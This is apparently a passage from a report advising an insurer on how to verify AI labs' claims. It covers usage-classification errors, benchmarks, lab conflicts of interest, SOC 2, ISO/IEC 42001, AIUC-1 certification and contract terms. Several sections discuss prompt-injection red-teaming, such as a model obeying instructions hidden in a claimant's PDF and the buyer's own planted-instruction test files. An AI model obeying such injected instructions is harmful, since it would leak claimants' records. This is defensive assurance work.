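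The two teams didn't count the same thing, which makes the tenfold gap less alarming than it would otherwise be. They studied different users, chatbots and months, and they matched tasks differently. Somerstep and colleagues also had fewer conversations and lowered the minimum for counting a task as in use. Any of these differences could account for the gap, and nobody can work out how much each contributed without Anthropic's logs. So the rebuild is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on one company's data, but it also gives an insurer reason to distrust any precise figure for how much AI is used in a particular job.

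It also found that protective services scored higher than in Anthropic's index, because O*NET lists some translation work in that category. Most people would assume the category covers police officers and guards. An insurer that looked up the score for claims adjusters without reading the tasks behind it could misread it in a similar way.

### How classification errors distort rare tasks

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether each conversation belongs to some category. Its sensitivity is the share of true members that it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-members that it correctly leaves out. The share it reports is then:

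observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

A classifier with an illustrative sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.95 would greatly overstate a category that makes up 2% of conversations. It would correctly flag 1.7% of all conversations and wrongly flag another 4.9%, which would put the category's share at 6.6%, more than three times the true figure. About three quarters of the flagged conversations wouldn't belong in the category. The same classifier would be fairly accurate for a common category, putting a true share of 37% at 34.6%.

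Reported trends are also inaccurate. If the true share doubles from 2% to 4%, the reported share rises from 6.6% to 8.2%. An insurer watching the category would think use had grown by about a quarter.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can use the formula to recover the true 2%, but the result is very sensitive to those rates. If the specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the same 6.6% would imply a true share of about 0.8%, and if it were 0.96, about 3.2%.

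Handa and colleagues checked their classifier by hand on 150 conversations that users had sent feedback on, which Anthropic's privacy policy allows its researchers to read. They judged the assigned task acceptable in 95.3% of cases for the 12 large groups, 91.3% for the middle level and 86% for individual tasks. Another label sorts conversations into automation (the user hands a task over) and augmentation (the user and Claude work on it together), and they judged it the best choice in 90.7% of cases.

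These scores are respectable, but they can't go into the formula because they measure how often an assigned label was acceptable, not sensitivity or specificity. People who send feedback also may not be typical users. With only 150 conversations, the true figure behind the 86% could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 91%, and the check must have covered less than 1% of O*NET's tasks. The scores are from early 2025 and don't carry over to questions that Anthropic has added since, such as the June classifier that sorts Claude's outputs into more than 30 types.

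A specificity of 0.95 is more realistic for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation is about work, than for a single O*NET task. Claude chooses from nearly 20,000 tasks and each wrong answer adds to only one, so most tasks collect very few false matches. But errors cluster in some tasks. If a popular coding task accounts for 5% of conversations, and Claude assigns one in fifty of those to a rare task with similar wording, the rare task gains 1,000 conversations in a sample of a million. Handa and colleagues count a task as in use if it has at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. Their estimates of depth are therefore more vulnerable to error than their estimates of which broad fields use AI most.

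Anthropic could settle much of this by hand-labelling a random sample of conversations, including ones its screen rejected, and publishing the sensitivity and specificity for each broad category. It could do this without revealing anything about any user.

### ChatGPT conversations and GDPval

OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT has the same limitation, because the conversations are private. According to Somerstep and colleagues, OpenAI matched the conversations to 332 broad work activities instead of individual tasks. This probably makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes them less useful to an insurer that wants to know about claims in particular. OpenAI gauged the model's performance by the sentiment users expressed in their chats, but a satisfied user may have received a wrong answer.

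Outsiders can check OpenAI's findings slightly more easily than Anthropic's Index, because WildChat also consists of ChatGPT conversations. In WildChat, 47% of conversations concerned work, which is close to OpenAI's own figure for June 2024. The top ten work activities that Somerstep and colleagues found included all of OpenAI's most common ones except working with computers. They disclose a gift from OpenAI among their funding, but their code and data are public, so readers can check the comparison.

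GDPval measures how well a model does work tasks that OpenAI sets. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People with experience in those occupations wrote the tasks and compared the AI's work with an expert's. In some occupations, they preferred the AI's work more than half the time. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, so anyone can run a new model on those. Reproducing the score is harder because it requires hiring experts from every occupation to judge the results. OpenAI also offered an automated grader, which costs much less but uses a model's judgement instead of the experts'. The other 1,100 tasks remain private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking whether the public ones are typical.

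The choice of tasks can matter more than the grading. In the same year as GDPval, Mazeika and colleagues collected complex projects from freelancers and found that AI agents could complete less than 3% of them. Both results are too old to describe today's models, but they show how a risk committee in 2025 could have concluded that AI was either about as good as experts or nearly useless at paid work, depending on which benchmark it saw.

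Somerstep and colleagues built a benchmark that is much easier to rerun, with almost 5,000 scenarios based on O*NET tasks and no human graders. The model they tested, Kimi K2.5, got about 60% of the required tool calls right and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow. But Kimi also wrote the scenarios, simulated the tools and, in the longer tests, played the user. Anyone with the computing budget can rerun the benchmark, but the results will reflect any blind spots Kimi has.

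### Claude users and other workers

Even with a perfect classifier, the data would cover only people who use Claude. For the June edition, Anthropic surveyed a random sample of users and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage. It acknowledges that the resulting sample is "not representative of the general population". People in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of respondents but 4% of US workers, and managers made up 23% of respondents but 7% of workers. Women made up 12% of the linked sample. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the study period, which removed the people who had found little use for Claude.

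In the survey, the people who handed the most work to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't fully rule out the simplest explanation, that enthusiasts delegate more. This affects how far an insurer can apply the findings, because claims handlers whose employer requires them to use a tool may feel quite differently about it from people who chose to use it.

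Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) comes closer to the insurer's situation because the researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and often said the most valuable uses involved reorganising jobs around AI. The sample excludes firms that tried Claude and gave it up. Interviewees' memories of hiring decisions would also be weaker evidence than the companies' payroll records, which an assessor could ask to see.

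Anthropic is the least typical workplace in this research. Its employment study, by Wilmers and colleagues, suggests that the company could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, gives reasons to doubt this. It reports that 59% of Anthropic staff said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. More than half of the staff thought that in 2030 AI would be capable of at least four fifths of their present job, compared with 5% of US workers.

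Anthropic's employees may be ahead of other workers because they have better tools and more practice. They also chose to work at an AI company, and many of them write software, where AI helps most. The study's finding about junior hiring is about juniors' share of technical posts. At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, that share can fall while the number of juniors rises. An insurer with a stable headcount couldn't assume that a falling share would come with more juniors.

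### Conflicts of interest

Both labs sell the product their economists study, but the direction of any resulting bias is hard to predict. Evidence that AI saves a lot of labour helps sell it to employers but can also alarm workers and legislators. A lab that has warned the public about job losses also has some interest in being proved right.

Reports in late 2025 suggested that this tension had become serious at OpenAI. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on WIRED's reporting, the economics researcher Tom Cunningham left that September, frustrated by limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a conflict between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad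 Light* adds that the company had reportedly become more guarded about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that Cunningham had moved to the evaluator METR.

OpenAI rejected the accusation and said its economists do rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should help build solutions as well as raise problems. The allegations come mostly from unnamed sources and one departing employee's message, and outsiders haven't seen any studies OpenAI may have held back. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it would also be a natural justification for delaying an awkward paper until there was a solution to announce with it.

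The five conditions for auditability don't help much with selective publication, because they apply to claims that a lab has made. An assessor could check every figure that OpenAI's economists published, find no errors, and still not know what they left out. To detect omissions, the assessor would need a list of the studies the team had begun, with the date and reason for stopping any that were never published. Medical researchers register trials in advance so that omissions of this kind can be detected.

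OpenAI has continued to publish on job losses. According to Morningstar, its economists estimated in April 2026 that 18% of US jobs were at "relatively higher risk" of elimination in the near term, but thought even these were more likely to change or expand than to disappear. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't avoid the subject altogether, though a company would have little reason to withhold a fairly reassuring result.

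Both labs bring in academic economists, which should make the labs' research more reliable. Members of OpenAI's Economist in Residence programme join the team part-time and lead their own work, and they have reputations outside the company to protect. But they depend on OpenAI for data and access while they are there, so an accountant would not treat them as independent assessors.

### Evidence on jobs from outside the labs

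Independent researchers can't see a lab's logs, but they can measure employment. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that since late 2022 French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

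The American and French results fit the pattern Anthropic's 58 companies described, with fewer openings and few dismissals. This makes the interviews more credible, since neither study relied on the memories of Anthropic's customers. The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about attributing the decline to AI. If employers also hire fewer young people for jobs that AI barely affects, something else must be reducing at least part of youth hiring, perhaps a weak economy. An insurer could reasonably tell its committee to watch junior hiring, but it couldn't cite any of this as proof that a claims model would reduce the insurer's own junior hiring.

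Outside research is sometimes less independent than it looks, because many researchers use the labs' data to decide which jobs count as exposed to AI. Anthropic publishes a measure called observed exposure, which is higher for jobs whose tasks appear often in the Index, and when that use is work-related and more automated. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used Index data to compare 321 occupations for the investment firm Apollo. It found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment.

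Another economist could rerun most of that analysis, since the wage data and the Index totals are both public. But if Claude assigned conversations to the wrong occupations, the rerun would contain the same mistakes. Edlich and Slok found the largest declines among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while Handa and colleagues had found relatively little AI use in low-wage jobs. The effect may be real, but it could also come from misclassified conversations or from the unusual rise in low wages after the pandemic, which was likely to slow with or without AI.

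Buyers now rely on the labs' own series, so a measure of exposure from a source that doesn't sell AI would help. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a tracking project with its first release in June, could become a useful second source.

### The code figures in Anthropic's share filing

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Infobae, the filing reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

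Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is more formal than a research post, and securities law makes companies liable for false statements in such filings. But the accountant's audit opinion covers the financial statements, which don't include counts of code, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an outsider has checked those counts. The version filed on October 26 had not yet taken effect, so Anthropic could still amend it.

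The meaning of Anthropic's figures depends heavily on whether it counts contributions as lines of code, changes submitted or changes that reached the finished product, and on how it treats code that Claude drafted and a person rewrote. The figures have already changed in retelling. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) says Claude writes 90% of Claude's code, which is narrower than all of the company's code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from before the filing, gives earlier figures of more than 80% of production code merged "through Claude" and eight times as much code per engineer per day as in 2021 to 2024. Part of the jump from eight to 45 must be real growth, unless the unit changed, but the baseline changed as well.

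Outsiders can at least check the two figures in the filing against each other. By the third quarter of 2026, an engineer's average daily code was at least 45 times its 2024 level. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, the engineer wrote at least 4.5 times as much as in 2024, which seems unlikely for someone who now has Claude to do it. If engineers still wrote about as much as they did in 2024, Claude's share would be close to 98%. "More than 90%" is consistent with that, but it would be an oddly modest description. The two figures may also count different kinds of code. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing one definition and a monthly series.

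Investors care about these numbers for reasons that buyers don't share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan that depends on AI improving AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. A high and rising share of code written by Claude is evidence that the plan is working. It is much weaker evidence about productivity, since an engineer can produce 45 times as much code without creating 45 times as much value for customers.

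Wilmers and colleagues have somewhat better evidence on that point. They looked beyond code and found that Anthropic was also closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. They followed the same employees over time and saw output rise as people adopted new AI tools, so the result can't be explained by the most productive staff getting the tools. But people may have adopted the tools when they had more work to get through. If Anthropic gave some teams access earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their workload, an assessor inside the company could test this using the dates each team first got access.

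The same study found that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. An insurer that measured its own gains by letters drafted or claims processed would have to find out how many of those a person had read.

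## What buyers ask for and what they receive

The insurer's security team has probably started work before anyone opens a system card. It follows a routine for new suppliers that is much older than large language models. The team decides how risky the purchase is, sends a questionnaire, collects documents under a confidentiality agreement and has specialists read them. Lawyers then negotiate the contract, and someone monitors the supplier until the contract ends. This process works fairly well for checking whether a lab protects its customers' files, but it wasn't designed to check how a model behaves. At most stages, the buyer sees no more of the red-team evidence than the public does.

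### Risk tiering and the questionnaire

Risk tiering means deciding how much checking a purchase needs. The US audit firm Schellman's guide *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) suggests starting with the AI agents that make the most decisions alone, see the most sensitive data or would do the most damage if they failed. A model that reads medical reports and suggests which claims to pay would rank high on all three, while the same model drafting job adverts would not. The insurer should therefore assign a tier to each use rather than to the supplier. A light review of a lab two years ago for a marketing chatbot would not justify approving that lab's model for claims.

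A supplier in a high tier usually gets a long questionnaire. Many buyers start from a standard one, such as those from Shared Assessments, a membership body for people who manage supplier risk, or the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. A supplier can answer the Alliance's questionnaire once and post the answers in a public registry called STAR. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) contains OpenAI's answers to yes-or-no questions about cloud security, last updated in June 2025. OpenAI tells customers on its *Security & privacy* page that the registry has "evaluated" its products, but OpenAI is listed at Level 1, which is a self-assessment. As of March 2026, the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) had a third-party certificate but no completed questionnaire.

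The Cloud Security Alliance has also published AI-specific guidance. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* ask auditors to confirm that a provider has version-controlled policies for model assurance, that a senior executive has approved them and that engineers have been trained in them. The policies should also cover automated model updates and retraining, which matters to a buyer who wants to know whether last month's test result still holds. But these checks all concern policies, so a lab could truthfully pass every one and still sell a model that obeys instructions hidden in a claimant's PDF.

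Some questionnaires get a little closer. *Procurement Pack*, from the supplier-rating site TrustAtlas, includes sample questions about a supplier's model card, red teaming and penetration tests. The site also shows the risk of relying on a ready-made profile instead of the lab's own answers. It lists OpenAI's status under ISO/IEC 42001 as "No / not disclosed", although OpenAI now advertises that standard on its security page.

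Any frontier lab will answer yes to "Do you red-team your models?" and probably send a link to the system card. The insurer would learn more by naming the model version and safeguard settings on its order form and asking how many prompt-injection scenarios the lab tried against that version, with how many attempts each. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's card already gives the number of attacks and attempts, so the insurer could ask about what the card omits, such as the checkpoint's identifier, the hours the attackers spent and the grader's error rate. It should also ask whether the lab has kept the transcripts. If the lab declines to answer, the risk committee will at least have the refusal in writing.

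Buyers are unlikely to ask about economic research, such as how Anthropic matches conversations to occupations, because these questionnaires grew out of security and privacy work.

### What the trust portals hold

Labs handle repeated requests through a trust portal, a website where customers can find compliance documents, some only after logging in. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers logged-in users a SOC 2 report for the year to June 30, 2026, and lets anyone view its certificate for ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. Anthropic lists SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management, for its commercial products and provides copies on request. Google Cloud publishes a long table of certifications for Gemini for Google Cloud, and its *ISO/IEC 42001* page gives the scope of its certificate for that standard.

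| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Type 2, July 2025 to June 2026 | Type 1 and Type 2 | SOC 2, plus SOC 1 and SOC 3, for Gemini for Google Cloud |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business products and models | Listed for commercial products | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app |
| STAR registry | Level 1, self-assessment | Level 2, based on the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Listed as compliant |

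Compliance coverage can differ between a vendor's products, so the insurer needs to check the exact product named on its order form. "Gemini for Google Cloud" and "the Gemini app", for example, are different products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the API under all three of the page's security and privacy frameworks, but OpenAI Presence under only two. Presence runs voice and chat agents and might well appeal to an insurer with a busy claims line.

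Buyers also ask for summaries of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a company's computer systems. Unlike red teaming, a penetration test of OpenAI's servers would not show whether the model gives away a claimant's records when a document contains instructions to do so. The summaries also give little detail. On its *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* page, Salesforce offers customers an attestation of a test of OpenAI from December 11 to 15, 2023, but warns that the document contains no details of vulnerabilities or findings. A buyer can learn only that a test took place and what it covered.

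A buyer may accept the confidentiality agreement with just a click. Salesforce also hosts an OpenAI SOC 2 report, and the terms on Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page bind the reader's whole company as soon as the reader opens the document. Anyone without authority to agree on the company's behalf is not allowed to open it. An analyst at the insurer should therefore check with the legal department first, and find out whether the terms allow the insurer to share the report with an outside adviser.

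None of these published lists includes red-team reports, transcripts or raw scores. On model safety, OpenAI's security page links to a public account of the company's approach, and the only safety research among the portal's updates is a link to a public blog post. Anthropic writes that it shares "some of these research findings" on its red team's blog, so Anthropic chooses which findings customers see there. A large customer that asks may get more in a private briefing, but the labs don't advertise this, and an analyst's notes from a briefing are poor evidence for an auditor.

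The portals also don't advertise any data behind the Economic Index or OpenAI's usage study, so customers have the same economic research as everyone else. But they can ask for logs and usage totals from their own account. An insurer deciding how to staff its claims department would find those more useful than a national average drawn from other people's conversations.

### Reading a SOC 2 report

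Specialists have to read the documents once they arrive, and the SOC 2 report is usually the longest. According to Mondaq, a Type 1 report assesses whether the company's controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked. A Type 2 report covers a period of time, so it is the one to ask for.

An experienced reader first checks the auditor's opinion for reservations, then reads the list of tests in which a control failed. The report should also list what customers must do for the controls to work, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. It may exclude the cloud companies that host the lab's systems, in which case the insurer will also need a report on them.

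For a claim such as "data are encrypted at rest", this comes close to meeting all five conditions for auditability. Problems arise when the insurer wants the report to support a claim about the model. Suppose one of a lab's controls required staff to red-team every model before release and a senior manager to review the results. The auditor would pick some releases and look for the test report and the manager's signature. If both were there each time, the auditor would conclude that the control worked, whether the attackers had succeeded 1% of the time or 60%.

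The period covered by OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report ended about nine weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This gap hardly matters for encryption, and a buyer can ask for a letter confirming that the controls haven't changed since. But an audit of that period can't support any conclusion about Astra's behaviour as a released product.

SOC 2 has five possible subjects, and a company chooses which to include. OpenAI's report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It omits processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even a report that included it would more likely cover whether requests and answers pass through the system intact than whether the model reads a medical report correctly.

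The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which writes the SOC 2 criteria, wants them to cover AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the October draft adds "points of focus" on topics including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and training data. Points of focus help an auditor judge a criterion, but a company doesn't have to satisfy every one. The change should produce better evidence that a lab has some defence against prompt manipulation, but it wouldn't require the lab to report how often the defence fails. Comments close on January 15, 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027. Unless a company adopts them early, buyers may not see a report covering a full year under the new criteria until about the end of 2028.

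In November the AICPA also proposed changes to how a company must describe its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These changes could help buyers at least as much, because the description determines what the auditor's opinion covers. If labs had to name the model versions and filters in use during the period, a buyer could at last connect the report to a system card.

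The value of a SOC 2 report also depends on the quality of the accountant's work. The Journal of Accountancy has reported warnings from accountants that high volumes of "fast and easy" SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. It also reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has since issued guidance to the accountants who review other firms' SOC 2 work. CertPro, a compliance company, says the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of those reviews from June 1, 2026, and wants auditors to adapt their tests to each client. These concerns probably apply less to OpenAI or Anthropic than to a small company that builds a claims tool on one of their models and needs a report quickly to win its first large customer. An insurer buying from such a company should look up the firm that signed the report, and be suspicious if the tests could apply to any software business.

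### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap, although a committee may expect it to because its title mentions AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation handles AI. A certifier checks, for example, that the company assesses risks, assigns people to deal with them and follows up when something goes wrong. Google Cloud tells its customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two labs could therefore hold the certificate and have quite different defences against prompt injection.

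EY CertifyPoint warns on its certificate for Google's quality management system, issued under a different ISO standard, that it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, because certifiers examine only samples. The same reasoning applies to an AI management system, so it is easy to read too much into Anthropic's description of its certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". A certifier can confirm that Anthropic has a process for setting and reviewing its thresholds without judging whether CB-2, its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, is set at the right level.

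The certificate still has some use, because a lab with a working management system is more likely to have kept its test records and to know who approved a release, and an auditor needs both to begin. The insurer could also ask for the statement of applicability, which is usually more informative than the certificate. In it, a certified company lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it left others out.

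### AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether "a particular agent's safeguards actually work", as the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) points out. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to try to measure this. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, which use tools and take actions as well as answering questions. Sensiba has a commercial reason to point out what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out, because it won full accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor in November.

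Certification involves a technical test and a more conventional audit. AIUC runs the test, attacking the agent with prompt injections and trying to make it leak data, invent facts, misuse its tools or produce harmful output. An accredited auditor reviews production code, settings and logs, along with the company's policies. Besides Sensiba, the auditors include Schellman, BDO and Grant Thornton. BSI, the British standards body, offers the audit of operational controls. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical test every quarter.

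KPMG (2026), for example, put aIQ Capture, an agentic platform it had built, through more than 900 technical tests, and a KPMG executive told CFO Dive that these identified no critical or major vulnerabilities. This is evidence about a specific product, which neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO certificate provides. But the tests covered several different problems. If they were split evenly among six, each would have had about 150 tests, and 150 independent tests without a serious failure are compatible with a true serious-failure rate of up to about 2%. A buyer would need to know how many tests covered prompt injection to judge how much the result implies about it, and would also want to know about the minor failures.

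The certificate covers the agent, not the underlying model. The certified products named in the trade press are applications, such as KPMG's platform, the coding tools Lovable and Cursor, and the audit software described in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). If the insurer buys a finished claims agent from a software company, AIUC-1 could be the most relevant document in the file. If it builds its own agent on a lab's API, another company's certificate won't help much, even if that company uses the same model, because the instructions, tools and data will be different. The insurer would have to get its own agent certified.

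A certified agent can also change when its model does. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Even with quarterly testing, a new model can be in use for almost three months before the next test.

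AIUC-1 requires much less for catastrophic misuse. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that require a company to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, and to keep a repository of model cards. Zeltser also warns that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society sections. A company that builds agents on someone else's model will probably document these guardrails by citing the lab's system card. The certificate could then be partly based on the lab's own claims, which the insurer had hoped it would corroborate.

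### Who gains from an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before 2008, when securities issuers paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance creates the opposite incentive, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, describes the tester as having "skin in the game" through insurance cover placed at Lloyd's of London.

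This is a serious argument, and insurers will recognise it because their own underwriters inspect factories before covering them. Its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself and how many certified companies buy the policy, and it applies only to losses the policy covers. If an agent quietly underpaid claimants who wrote in poor English, the harm might never lead to an insured loss, and AIUC would have little financial reason to look for it.

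A less discussed problem is that AIUC helps companies prepare for its own test. According to Schellman, the AIUC team finds the gaps in a company's policies and technical safeguards, helps close them and then runs the evaluation. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), argues in *Schellman CEO* that when a firm evaluates controls it helped design, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny". Desai was writing about evaluators hired by frontier labs, but the point applies equally to AIUC. Schellman says it only assesses and doesn't advise, so its part of the work is better protected from this conflict.

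The people in this market also know each other. Schellman, which issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, says AIUC's founders include people from Anthropic. These ties aren't improper, and a new field has few experts to draw on, but they weaken the appearance of independence.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The combination makes sense because accountants know how to examine controls and AIUC has a method for testing agents by attacking them. Buyers would get one package covering a product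 and the company that runs it. But a lab wouldn't have to open its red-team files, and AIUC would still have an interest in selling insurance.

### What the contract can add

A lab that publishes a system card is not making a promise to any particular customer. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, cautions that security commitments on OpenAI's web pages may not bind the company unless the signed agreement incorporates them. The same caution applies to figures in a system card. The insurer's lawyers would want the dated card attached to the contract if the 8.5% attack success rate for Astra mattered to the insurer's decision.

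They would then have to decide what to ask the lab to warrant. A lab can't sensibly guarantee that attackers will succeed no more than 8.5% of the time, because it doesn't control the attackers or the insurer's documents. It could much more easily warrant that it ran the test as described, on the version named, and that it knows of no later result that would make the figure misleading. A lab that is confident in its research should find this hard to refuse, but its lawyers may refuse anyway, since standard software terms tend to disclaim performance warranties. If the contract caps liability at a year's fees, $400,000 in this case, a leak of claim files could easily cost the insurer many times what it could recover from the lab. A right to end the contract without penalty if the card turns out to be wrong may be worth more than a claim for damages.

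"Audit rights" can mean a right to receive reports or a right to inspect. Suppliers with thousands of customers usually prefer to provide reports, and treat their SOC 2 report as sufficient. For red-team results, an insurer might have more success asking the lab to let a specialist both sides trust read the transcripts behind one specific number and report whether they support it. This is a much smaller request than a right to audit the lab, and the transcripts can stay on the lab's premises.

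A clause on model changes has to define "change". API customers can often keep their application on a dated version of a model, and labs give notice before they retire one. This protects the insurer from an unexpected new model but not from a new filter, system prompt or fallback model under the same name, any of which could alter the results of a prompt-injection test. The clause should cover these changes as well as new versions, and require enough notice for the insurer to run its own tests. A lab will want an exception for urgent fixes, and it should have one, because delaying a filter against a new attack by 30 days helps nobody. The lab could notify customers afterwards.

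Incident clauses tend to have a similar gap. They usually cover breaches of the customer's data, but not the discovery of a way to make a model ignore its instructions when no data have leaked. The insurer would still want to know, since a fraudster might learn the method from the same blog post the insurer reads. Labs have a fair reason to hesitate, because a warning to thousands of customers will also reach some attackers. It seems a reasonable compromise for the lab to notify customers once it has blocked the method, or after a set number of days if it can't.

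The insurer will also want to test the model directly by attacking it, and it needs the lab's permission first. OpenAI's bug bounty programme gives safe harbour to people who test its security in good faith, but an insurer shouldn't assume that this covers hundreds of attempts to make the model misbehave inside the insurer's claims system. The lab's monitoring would pick up activity that looks much like abuse, and the lab might suspend the account. Written permission should specify the account, the dates and the kinds of attack, and should let the insurer show the results to its auditor and regulator.

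General advice to AI buyers still covers little of this. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) recommends getting export formats, price caps and renewal terms in writing, keeping audit trails in-house and agreeing on a baseline before launch. The list doesn't include safety-test evidence. The advice about a baseline is good, though, and following it answers the economic question better than a lab's research can. If, before deploying the model, the insurer records how long claims take and how many people handle them, and it ties part of the fee to an agreed improvement, it has less need to know whether the Economic Index describes claims handlers accurately.

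### Size, regulation and resellers

The terms a buyer can win depend largely on how much work they require from the lab. Disclosing a checkpoint identifier or the number of attacker hours takes almost no work, and once the lab has worked out the answer, it can give it to every customer. A specialist's visit takes staff time for each customer who requests one. So a small broker that accepts standard terms online should press for information the lab could publish, preferably together with other customers through a trade association. A national insurer with a large contract can ask for a visit, a named contact or its own wording on model changes.

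Regulation also helps buyers, because a lab finds a regulatory requirement harder to refuse than a customer's preference. Insurers in the European Union, for example, must by law secure certain audit rights from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A lab that wants to sell to banks and insurers has to offer some version of these rights, and once it has drafted the clause for one regulated customer, the next has less to negotiate. Several insurers could also appoint a joint auditor, as financial firms have done with cloud providers.

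Many insurers already have a negotiated agreement with a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and may be able to add a lab's model to it instead of starting from the lab's standard terms. This may get them better audit rights and higher liability caps. But the cloud company didn't red-team the model and may know no more about the results than the insurer does. The lab has the evidence but may have no contract with the insurer, in which case a question about a transcript or a notice about a filter has to go through the cloud company. Before signing, the insurer should find out who would answer such a question, and whether the lab's published tests used the same safeguards as the cloud version.

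Documents that reach a buyer indirectly can also be old. The OpenAI penetration test on Salesforce's site took place almost three years ago, before OpenAI released any of the models it now sells as current.

### Monitoring after signature

Most companies review important suppliers once a year, when a new SOC 2 report arrives. That's too slow for a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, with Fable 5.1 in between, so an insurer that adopted each release but held reviews only in June would have used two new versions without reviewing either. Customers should instead review a model whenever it or its safeguards change. They can compare the new system card with a saved copy of the old one and ask the lab about any test that has disappeared.

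The insurer can also keep a private set of old claim files with planted instructions, and test each new version of the model on them before putting it into use. The insurer would know which version and settings it had tested and would have all the transcripts, though a clean run wouldn't prove that the model never fails.

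## What the law entitles a buyer to see

An insurer that can't negotiate access to information may still have a legal right to some of it. The European Union and several US states have passed disclosure rules for AI developers in the past three years, and banks and insurers have older duties to check their suppliers. As of December 2026, most of these rules give customers the same information as the public and give more to a government office. The clearest exception is an EU law that gives financial firms audit rights over their technology suppliers.

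### Building on a model and using one

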